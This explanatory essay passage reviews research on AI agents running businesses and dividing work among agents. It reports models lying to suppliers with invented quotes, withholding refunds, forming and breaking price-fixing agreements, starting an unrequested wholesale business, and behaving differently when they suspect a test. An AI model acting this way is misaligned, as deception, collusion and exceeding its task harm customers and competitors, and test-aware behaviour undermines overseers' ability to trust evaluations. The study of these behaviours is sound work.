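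Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organize against it, so a gradual decline without serious opposition would be historically unusual. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself cause sudden social upheaval. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that pressure in one area would undermine attempts to resist in another. Neither side can show how strong the resistance would be. But a firm that plans to remove its human managers should allow for strikes, boycotts and new laws, which a comparison of operating costs leaves out.

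### When a group has an aim of its own

It is hard to know whether saying that a market "wants" production means anything. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for calling a group an agent in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. Under their conditions, an agent must represent how things are, have some motivation about how they should be, and be able to act on the two together. The bar is low, since their opening example is a small robot that moves around a table setting fallen cylinders upright.

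They also showed how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three managers will stock a new kettle only if it is safe and will sell. The first thinks it meets both conditions. The second thinks it is safe but won't sell, and the third thinks it will sell but isn't safe. Most of them believe it is safe and most believe it will sell, but most oppose stocking it. To be consistent, the group must hold at least one view that most of its members reject. A group of AI agents could likewise settle on a plan that most of them would have rejected individually.

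Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a more practical test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. The test involves changing the link between a system's actions and their results, then checking whether its behavior changes.

Suppose the ten-agent shop's rival closes, so that higher prices now bring more profit. Each pricing agent still picks a rise or a cut at random, so no agent passes the test on its own. The agents and the loop together pass, because the loop now keeps rises and reverses cuts. If the loop has a target, the system passes only until it meets that target. The test can also show which aim a system has. The loop reverses a price cut that raises sales but lowers profit, so the system is pursuing profit rather than sales.

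Alchian's travellers also pass this test as a group. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, different travellers keep going, although none has changed direction. But this works only if some travellers keep setting out on the other roads. A market in which all firms use the same AI system might fail the test because the firms are too alike.

Applying the test to the production web would mean finding cases where more production leaves less for shareholders, and seeing which of the two the companies pursued. Nobody has run that experiment on an economy, so Critch's account of what automated companies would pursue remains a hypothesis. The test is feasible and useful for a single firm. A system that passes will tend to get around obstacles. If the owner forbids kettle prices below £19 and the loop can order other tasks, it may settle on offering a free tea towel with every kettle, which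 has much the same effect as a lower price.

### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Pricing software provides the best evidence so far of AI systems jointly producing a result that nobody asked for. Hadfield and Koh review several studies in which independent pricing algorithms reached *supracompetitive* prices, meaning prices higher than competition would normally allow.

In the best-known study, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market over many thousands of rounds. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and each learned only from its own profits. They ended up with high prices and most of the extra profit that a cartel could have made. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round, its rival cut prices in response. Over the next few rounds both returned to the high price, much as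 the walkers got back on course to the restaurant.

Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them seemed to have adopted the software. Stations with no local competitors did not gain. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that was only better at judging demand should have helped the isolated stations too. But the researchers couldn't see how the software worked, and they may have misidentified some of the stations using it.

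Language models can do this without long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in a similar simulated market, and the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The models' written reasoning suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars.

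High prices alone don't show that algorithms have a joint strategy. Abada and Lambin (2023) suggested that the algorithms may have explored too little to discover that undercutting is profitable, and found that forcing them to explore more pushed prices back towards the competitive level. Calvano's experiment is stronger evidence of a joint strategy because when one algorithm was forced to cut its price, the other retaliated. But retaliation doesn't require either algorithm to represent a shared goal, only that each has learned to respond to the other in a way that keeps prices up.

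The pricing studies also don't fully match the ten-agent shop, because each algorithm already had an open-ended aim, its own profit. They therefore can't show that bounded tasks add up to an unbounded one, but they do show that checking each system separately can miss what the systems do together. They also complicate the argument that competition will force people out. If AI pricing keeps margins high, firms can more easily afford a slow human manager, at the expense of customers such as those of the petrol stations.

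### General ability spread across many agents

Groups of agents may also have *abilities* that no member has. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that human-level general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that trade skills and hand each other tasks, rather than as a single model. Agents that separately find suppliers, negotiate and set prices could together run much of a shop. Drexler expected general ability to come from a collection of services and thought this would make it safer. Tomašev and colleagues see it as a risk, and one that tests of individual models would miss. They recommend controlling the markets where agents deal with each other, for example by keeping them separate from the wider economy, recording transactions and tracking agents' reputations.

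The paper argues that such a network could exist, but doesn't report that anyone has found one. Its advice fits the ten-agent shop, where testing every pricing agent for months might not reveal that the shop was maximizing profit, but reading the few lines of code in the loop would. If agents hire each other across hundreds of companies, there may be no such code to read. An inspector would then have to infer the system's aim by changing what is profitable and watching how the agents respond.

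## Experiments that divide tasks between AI managers and AI workers

Researchers can measure whether splitting work among AI agents is worthwhile by giving the same jobs to one agent and to a team with an AI manager. The idea goes back to experiments on people. From about 2018, the research organization Ought studied *factored cognition*, in which people tried to solve hard problems in small pieces, with each person seeing only a little of the whole. In one design, programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. Language models can now do the small pieces, so researchers can repeat such tests hundreds of times.

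### Finding the places to cut

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's work as a graph with one point for each step. An arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one if the agent would do clearly worse at the later step without the earlier result. An arrow is a *bridge edge* if removing it splits the graph into two unconnected pieces. A bridge edge is a good place to hand work to a subagent, because only one result has to pass between the two pieces.

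Suppose the housewares shop wants to know how much spare stock to keep for a slow supplier. The first five steps work out the supplier's average delay, and the last five use that average to set the stock level. A single agent that rereads all its earlier results at every step does 45 rereadings in total. If two agents do five steps each, each does 10 rereadings of its own results, and the second also rereads the average at each of its five steps, for a total of 25. If the second agent needed all five of the first agent's results at every step, the total would be 45, the same as for a single agent.

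Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting the graph at a bridge edge never increases this rereading. Their proof assumes somebody knows the whole graph. But the graph takes shape only as the agent works, so an orchestrator has to guess where the bridges will be.

They then compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods and their own method, SAIGE, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge. All the methods used the same agent software and at most four agents. The scores below are percentages.

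| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole code library) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
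| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

The existing methods did worse than a single agent in all 12 comparisons on the two coding benchmarks, but better in nine of 12 on research and everyday tasks. The three exceptions all came from one method. Its designers meant it to mix different models, but Yuan and colleagues ran it on one model at a time.

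The results tables give no margins of error. The Terminal Bench percentages are consistent with 83 tasks tried three times each. With 249 attempts per method, chance could produce a gap of about seven points. DeepSeek's five-point drop with the best existing method could therefore be chance, but its nine-point drop with the worst probably isn't. Twelve results in the same direction are also unlikely to be due to chance, although they aren't fully independent because they share the same tasks and single-agent runs.

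A failed attempt to run the video game *Doom* on a simulated processor shows why coding work is hard to divide among agents. One agent chose the build settings, while another kept testing the result and asking for a new build. Neither knew how the simulated machine laid out its memory, so they repeated this cycle without making progress. Multi-agent methods got stuck like this more often on the coding benchmarks. On the looser tasks, single agents more often lost track of the work and stopped early.

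More agents didn't reliably help either. The everyday tasks had an average of 2.8 bridge edges, enough to cut each task into about four pieces, and SAIGE did best on them with a limit of four agents. Raising the limit to six lowered DeepSeek's score from 71.8 to 64.0 and nearly doubled the amount of text the agents read. Letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered the score.

*AOrchestra* (2026), by contrast, reports that a system with subagents beat its rivals on three benchmarks, including command-line and code-repair tasks. But those rivals used different agent software, so some of the gain may have come from better software rather than dividing the work.

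### Teams with the same budget as one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, is the largest of these comparisons and the one Anchan and Sen cited for the drop of up to 70% on sequential planning. It tested nine models on six benchmarks. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team, with the same total computing budget every time.

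Teams did best on financial analysis, where a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. One agent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

Teams did worst on making objects in the video game Minecraft. A single agent succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 28% for a team with a coordinator and 17% for a team whose members didn't communicate. For one item, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left less of the budget for the only agent doing necessary work.

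Dividing the work lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team. Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they may understate what teams can do for a firm willing to pay for more computation. The software results are also imprecise because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks on each of the two coding benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If they are right, teams will become less useful as models improve. The evidence for this rule is weaker than the evidence for the effect of task structure. The statistical term representing the rule was no longer significant when the analysis accounted for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Teams whose members talked to each other also still did slightly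 better than single agents on a set of office tasks where single agents succeeded 63% of the time.

The coding and Minecraft results fit Ethiraj and Levinthal's advice to err towards bigger modules. A firm could still divide tightly coupled work to limit each agent's role, but it would get worse results.

### How good the manager has to be

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) tested AI managers on real bugs from open-source software. The manager could read and write text but couldn't open the code. It told workers what to look for, read their reports, wrote a plan and reviewed the repair. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the strong model and GPT-5-mini as the weak one.

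| Arrangement | Solved, full set of 200 | Solved, subset of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak worker | 124 (62%) | 32 (64%) |
| Strong agent alone | 120 (60%) | 29 (58%) |
| Strong reviewer, weak worker | 106 of 199 (53%) | – |
| Weak agent alone | 101 (51%) | 22 (44%) |
| Weak manager, weak worker | – | 21 (42%) |

Liu gives no significance tests, but a simple one shows that luck could produce a gap of nearly ten percentage points on 200 problems. The strong manager's lead of four problems over the strong agent therefore means little, and the two arrangements performed roughly equally. The difference between 21 and 22 problems is even weaker evidence, since identical runs on ten problems solved five one time and four the next. Liu concludes that a weak manager is worse than none, but the figures show only that it brought no visible benefit while using about five times as many tokens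 (the chunks of text that models process).

Adding a strong manager raised the weak worker's score from 101 to 124, a difference that would arise by luck about one time in 50. With the same worker and procedure, the pair solved 32 of 50 problems when the manager was strong and 21 when it was weak, a difference that would arise by luck about one time in 35. The weak manager wrote plausible plans that named nonexistent files or missed the cause of the bug, and the worker carried them out.

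In the "strong reviewer" arrangement, the worker did the job without direction from the strong model, which only approved the result or asked for changes. This arrangement solved 53% of tasks, hardly more than the worker alone. The nine-point gap between reviewing and full management could still be chance, at odds of about one in 13. If the gap is real, human owners who only approve or reject finished work may also add much less than those who help to plan it.

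The strong model used about 6,600 tokens per problem as a manager, compared with 30,000 when it did everything itself, although the total including the worker's tokens rose to about 67,000. So a scarce, expensive model can handle more problems by managing. But the manager had to respond between three and seven times on each problem, so a person in that role could easily become a bottleneck.

Denying the manager access to the code seemed to help. In early trials with access, the manager tended to respond that somebody had already fixed the bug, though Liu tried this on only five problems. But without access, a manager can plan only around what the reports mention. The plan for one bug omitted a necessary parameter, and the team fixed the bug only because the worker noticed.

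*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as managers, giving each the same pool of workers and the same 400 problems, which ranged from downloading batches of files to writing long surveys. The managers couldn't use tools or answer the problems themselves. Average scores ranged from 25.2 for a small Qwen model to 50.5 for GPT-5.4. Managers were generally worse at combining the workers' results than at splitting the work or assigning it. Spending more didn't reliably help, since weak managers often paid for repeated work.

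The worker models scored between 17.9 and 24.4 when they worked alone, so even the weakest manager slightly beat them on average. But Gao and colleagues didn't test the strongest managers working alone, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.4 should have delegated.

Kim and colleagues' results seem to contradict these. On a web-research benchmark, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator beat teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers, in all three model families. This is only one benchmark, and the type of task may explain the difference. Success in web research depends largely on what each worker finds, while Liu's workers needed someone to tell them where the bug was and how to fix it.

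Even a very narrow management job seems to require some minimum ability. In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), the manager only chose which earlier solution the next worker should try to improve, and it couldn't suggest ideas. The model used as the worker struggled with that choice, so the researchers used a stronger model as the manager.

### Where teams of agents go wrong

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of seven popular multi-agent systems into 14 types, using more than 1,600 records of runs. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures came from how people had set up the system, such as with unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from agents misunderstanding each other or failing to pass on information, and the rest came from poor checking or stopping too soon. Better instructions alone didn't fix most of these failures.

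The largest category suggests that bounded tasks may be hard to write. The percentages are rough, though, because several causes often act together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later catalogue, allows each failure to have several labels for this reason.

Dividing the work can also help catch mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams whose members had no contact succeeded 37% of the time on average. Teams with a coordinator that checked the members' work succeeded 46% of the time, about the same as a single agent, but took nearly four times as many turns.

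Waites built a writing system on this principle. One agent drafts a text, another checks it against the sources, and a critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 small tasks, the checker classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as containing fabrication, and the system completed 69% of the tasks after an average of 4.3 rounds. There was no single-agent version for comparison, so these figures don't show whether dividing the work helped. All the agents also ran on the same family of models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

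### Managers trained for the job

Liu thinks training holds AI managers back because it teaches models to do whole jobs themselves and gives them little practice at delegating. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to manage. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that score well. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes training only the manager, not the workers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other company among its sources that had publicly described training a manager this way.

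The Kimi model learns when to start subagents. Its training counts *critical steps*, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, so the model gains nothing by starting subagents that don't shorten the job. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* says that the model can now direct up to 300 subagents and that it reduces critical steps by a factor of 3 to 4.5 in large searches. This reduction measures speed, not the quality of the answers.

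In Gao and colleagues' test, an earlier version, Kimi K2.5, came ninth of the ten managers overall, but second on two of the three tasks that depended most on delegation. It kept more subagents running at once than any other model, but some models saved more time with fewer. Having to work in Gao and colleagues' software instead of Moonshot's may have put it at an unfair disadvantage, but even so, its training hadn't made it a good manager in general.

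Other trained orchestrators take on more of the work that a human owner would otherwise do. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the person supplies only the request. The orchestrator proposes its own intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks, chooses an agent for each one, combines the results and decides whether to start another round.

### Who chose the goal

Every benchmark gives the manager a goal, such as fixing a bug or answering a question, and a way to score the result. Such tests can show when splitting the work helps and how much the manager's ability matters, but not who should choose the goal. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) say in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that management sets a company's goals, while the user or provider sets those of a system of AI agents. That describes how people set up such systems today, and none of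 these experiments tested an alternative.

Waites's writing system came closer to an open-ended project when it wrote the paper about itself. People directed the work across roughly 500 small writing projects, correcting errors and deciding which ideas deserved attention. Waites considers this direction essential but didn't try producing the paper without it.

These experiments also didn't compare a human manager with an AI manager on the same work. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) tested a small part of the manager's job, choosing whom to ask. People could answer questions themselves or give up points to hand them over, 7 for another person and 3 for an AI system. They couldn't overrule the helper's answer. When they had both helpers but no guidance on which to use, they got 58% right, which was worse than people in a pilot study who had no help. The harm was greatest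 on school mathematics.

An orchestrator also has to divide a project and fit the results together, which those participants never had to do. A direct test would give a person and an AI system the same workers and projects, and would have to count the hours the workers spent waiting for the person.

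## Simulated companies run by AI

Some researchers test how AI agents handle open-ended goals by putting an agent in charge of a simulated company and telling it to make as much money as it can. The simulation stops on a fixed day, but no amount of money completes the goal, whereas a bug report or a research question can be resolved. The agent also has to choose its own subgoals.

### A software company for 500 days

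In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), AI agents run NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. Each agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and is scored on the cash it has at the end. The simulation ends early if the agent runs out of cash. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with business customers. It can search 19 tables of company records, but it has to infer what customers want and how satisfied they are. Customers also come to expect more as competitors improve their products.

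The company has to spend money long before it earns any. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows some of the results.

| Player | Bankrupt runs, out of 3 | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
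| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | None (bankrupt by day 59) |
| Simple rule-based program | – | $15.8 million |

The best run alone makes the models look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so its average across the three was about $3.8 million. An investor with a hundred companies might accept that risk, but somebody who owns one shop probably wouldn't. Qwen never went bankrupt, but even its best run lost nearly two-thirds of the starting money.

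The rule-based program, which uses no AI, did better than every model. It charges $12, $25 or $55 a month and serves a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to them. It stops that spending if cash falls to $100,000.

This result shows that a simple, steady strategy could beat everything the models came up with, if somebody already knew which strategy to use. It doesn't show that a person would have found that strategy. No people played, and the program had two advantages that a human owner wouldn't have. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same simulated market and reported the best one. The program also bought advertising using the simulator's own table of which channels work for which customers, which the agents couldn't see. The result is therefore only limited evidence for the housewares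 shop's method, in which a person chooses the limits and somebody else does routine work within them.

The score also differs from what most owners want. Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420. Both kept the cash they had made, so they still came second and third among the models. Fable 5 still had customers in the final week. An owner who wanted the business to survive day 501 would have to include that in the goal. The choice of goal matters more when the agent pursues it well.

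Each run was also less continuous than it looks, because at the start of every simulated week the software erased the agent's record of what it had done, except for a notes file that the agent could edit. NovaMind's chief executive worked in about 71 separate sessions, each covering one simulated week and linked to the next by notes. This resembles the outer loop in the ten-agent shop, except that the agent had the overall aim in every session. Results also depended heavily on the software. When Chen and colleagues instead ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two products for programmers, the agents took fewer actions per simulated day and made less money.

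In another variant, agents had only 50 days to maximize their cash, and no model ended above $1 million. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. They may be right, but 50 days may also be too short for investments to pay off, since Fable 5 had spent over a third of its money by day 30 of its best long run. If so, the best strategy would be to spend almost nothing and finish at or just below $1 million, which would still count as failing to make a profit.

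Chen and colleagues list YC-Bench, an April 2026 benchmark of long-term planning and consistent execution, among earlier tests of work that unfolds over time.

### Choosing between four advisers

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different benchmark with the same name. It tests whether models can do one part of a chief executive's job, moving money between business units. Four advisers, responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, each have private information and want different things, and the model has to turn their advice into a plan. Under the proposal, people would keep this work of combining advice.

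A fixed set of rules scored the plans for 13 scenarios. All five models scored highest for obeying hard constraints, such as spending caps (79 to 93 out of 100), and lowest for judging how bold to be (58 to 70). Models that engaged more with the conflicting advice also tended to act less decisively.

The results are weak evidence of what AI can do now, because the models were small or old and attempted each scenario only once. A single model also wrote the advisers' views and made the decision in one pass, so it never had to question a separate adviser. Two of the five models scored much better on the scenarios labeled hardest than on the easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty levels aren't reliable. Nobody simulated what happened to the companies afterwards, so a high score means only that a plan matched the researchers' idea of good strategy.

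### A vending machine for a year

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, sets a smaller problem. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may overcharge, send different goods or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year. In the *Arena* version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores them separately.

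Scores rose quickly during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of about $8,000 in February. Opus 4.7 later averaged $10,937 and Opus 5 averaged $11,182, effectively a tie because Andon Labs gives margins of error of more than $1,000 for both. By late September, GPT-6 Sol had reached $14,428 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

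Success at one simulated business doesn't guarantee success at another. Fable 5, the best model at running NovaMind, ended its simulated year of running a vending business with only about $5,700. Newer models don't always earn more either, since Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5.

These agents are cheap to run compared with a human manager. A simulated year costs about $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. At $20 an hour, $810 would buy about 40 hours of a person's time, or less than an hour a week. If an owner wanted to approve every order, the owner's time would soon cost more than the agent. Astra makes $1,087 more than Sol, but $706 of that goes to its higher fees.

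### Lies, refunds and price agreements

The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 make profit and the bank balance the agent's primary goal, and state that only the final balance counts. Opus 4.6's instructions also told it to do "whatever it takes" to maximize that balance, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.6 promised one customer a $3.50 refund and never sent it.

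Several models invented quotes to get better prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier for a discount, but the supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the rival matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or if the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

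In the Arena, a model can also profit by breaking an agreement with its competitors. In a July contest with Opus 5 and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If customers bought 90 drinks a day and always chose the cheapest, three machines charging $2.15 would each sell 30 and make a profit of $19.50. A machine that undercut the others by a cent could sell all 90 and make $57.60.

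TechFeed reported that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the July tests, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. It also started a wholesale business that nobody had asked for, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. An agent whose job was to refill one machine would have had no reason to do this.

Not every model behaved this way, and those that behaved worst didn't always earn the most. The balances below come from solo runs, while the last column describes behaviour when other agents were present.

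| Model | Average solo balance | Lied to suppliers | Took part in price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
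| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | None reported |

The three models that didn't lie to suppliers averaged about $10,900, and the six that did averaged about $10,700. Because the models differ in ability, we can't tell from these averages whether lying helps any one of them earn more. But GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so lying isn't necessary for a high score. The models all had the same goal and only some lied, so an instruction to maximize profit doesn't by itself determine whether an agent lies.

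GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs also later reported that GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and never accepted a price agreement. Working alone, though, GPT-5.5 made about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7.

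Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception of earlier Claude models and made fewer price agreements, but earned much less. Most of the losses had little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Earnings improved considerably when Andon Labs reduced the amount of reasoning the model did, possibly because it could then remember more of what had happened.

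The improvement in conduct didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent far more emails to other agents, so it had more chances to make such deals. It still refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

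Vending-Bench may reward lying more than a real market would. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays its suppliers and can give an agent credit for unrealistic promises. They used fixed rules for most of NovaMind's market partly to avoid this. A real wholesaler might ask to see the rival quote, or stop dealing with a customer who kept inventing them.

### The missing human owner

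These tests don't include the arrangement that matters most for the proposal, in which a human owner gives the same models bounded tasks. A useful experiment would run three versions of the vending business. In the first, the agent would get the usual open-ended goal. In the second, a person would set weekly jobs, such as filling the machine for no more than $200, and handle anything those jobs left out. In the third, another AI agent would set the jobs. The researchers could then compare profits, misconduct and hours of human time.

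Bounded tasks would probably have prevented Opus 5's wholesale business, but they might not prevent lying. An agent told to buy 200 cans at $1 each by Thursday still has a reason to invent a quote until it gets the cans. A clear rule against lying might work better, even if the agent keeps an open-ended goal. The experiment should also test this combination, to help distinguish the effect of limiting the task from the effect of the owner's rules about honesty.

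### When the model suspects a test

An agent might cheat a simulated customer but treat a real one fairly. Some models reason this way. Fable 5, for example, wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If that was its real reason, it might behave better in an actual shop.

But a model can also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which one extra line told the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in a tempting test environment from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the earlier Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the findings tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and didn't involve running a business. Still, if Fable 5.2 reacted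 the same way to a simulated shop, its behaviour would look better there than in a real one.

Suspicion can also affect earnings. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes Fable 5.2 recalling the Vending-Bench paper during its run, including how the simulator calculates sales. When a supplier went out of business, the model treated this as a trap. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and ranked 12th. Some caution was reasonable because Vending-Bench includes dishonest suppliers, but the low score may partly reflect how the model acts when it expects a trick.

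Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked for signs of this in its own tests. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

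The objection is a good reason not to treat the rates of lying and price-fixing as forecasts for real shops, but it doesn't show that the real rates would be lower. According to TechFeed, Vending-Bench co-creator Lukas Petersson argues that nobody has established that AI models distinguish a benchmark from real business as reliably as people distinguish a video game from life. Andon Labs also runs trials with real money, including *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents start their own businesses.

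## Real shops and start-ups run by AI

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic moved the vending business from simulation to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with a few baskets on top and an iPad for payments. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran it, and most of its customers were Anthropic employees.

### Claudius and its customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs set the overall goal of running the shop profitably and avoiding bankruptcy. Claudius chose the subgoals, including what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. Anthropic reports that Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop when Claudius asked. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

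Claudius was good at finding suppliers, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but its shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When tungsten cubes became a craze in the office, it sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. After one employee pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

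Claudius had unusual customers. Many tried to make it misbehave for fun, and they could get free drinks from the staff fridge next to the vending machine. But this explains only part of the loss, because nobody tricked Claudius into ignoring the offer for Irn-Bru.

Claudius was also unpredictable. At the end of March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

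### An AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius got newer models, a customer database and stock records that showed what each item had cost. It also got a boss, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, which turned the profit goal into targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back to Cash. An AI system was now doing the part of the owner's job that the proposal would leave to people.

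The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to be lenient with a customer, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. A shop can cut its discounts sharply and still give away more money, because a refund can lose more than a discount. If a T-shirt costs the shop $12 and sells for $20, a 10% discount still leaves a profit of $6, while a full refund to somebody who keeps the shirt loses $12.

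Cash made other mistakes. One of its messages listed sales of $2,649.20 towards a $15,000 target and put the gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low. On some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

The business did start to make money, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of the chief executive. It gives more credit to a rule requiring Claudius to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic also credits the separation of roles, with a third agent, Clothius, taking over custom clothing and gifts so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. By Simon's reasoning, this is a good place to split the work because the two jobs have little to do with each other.

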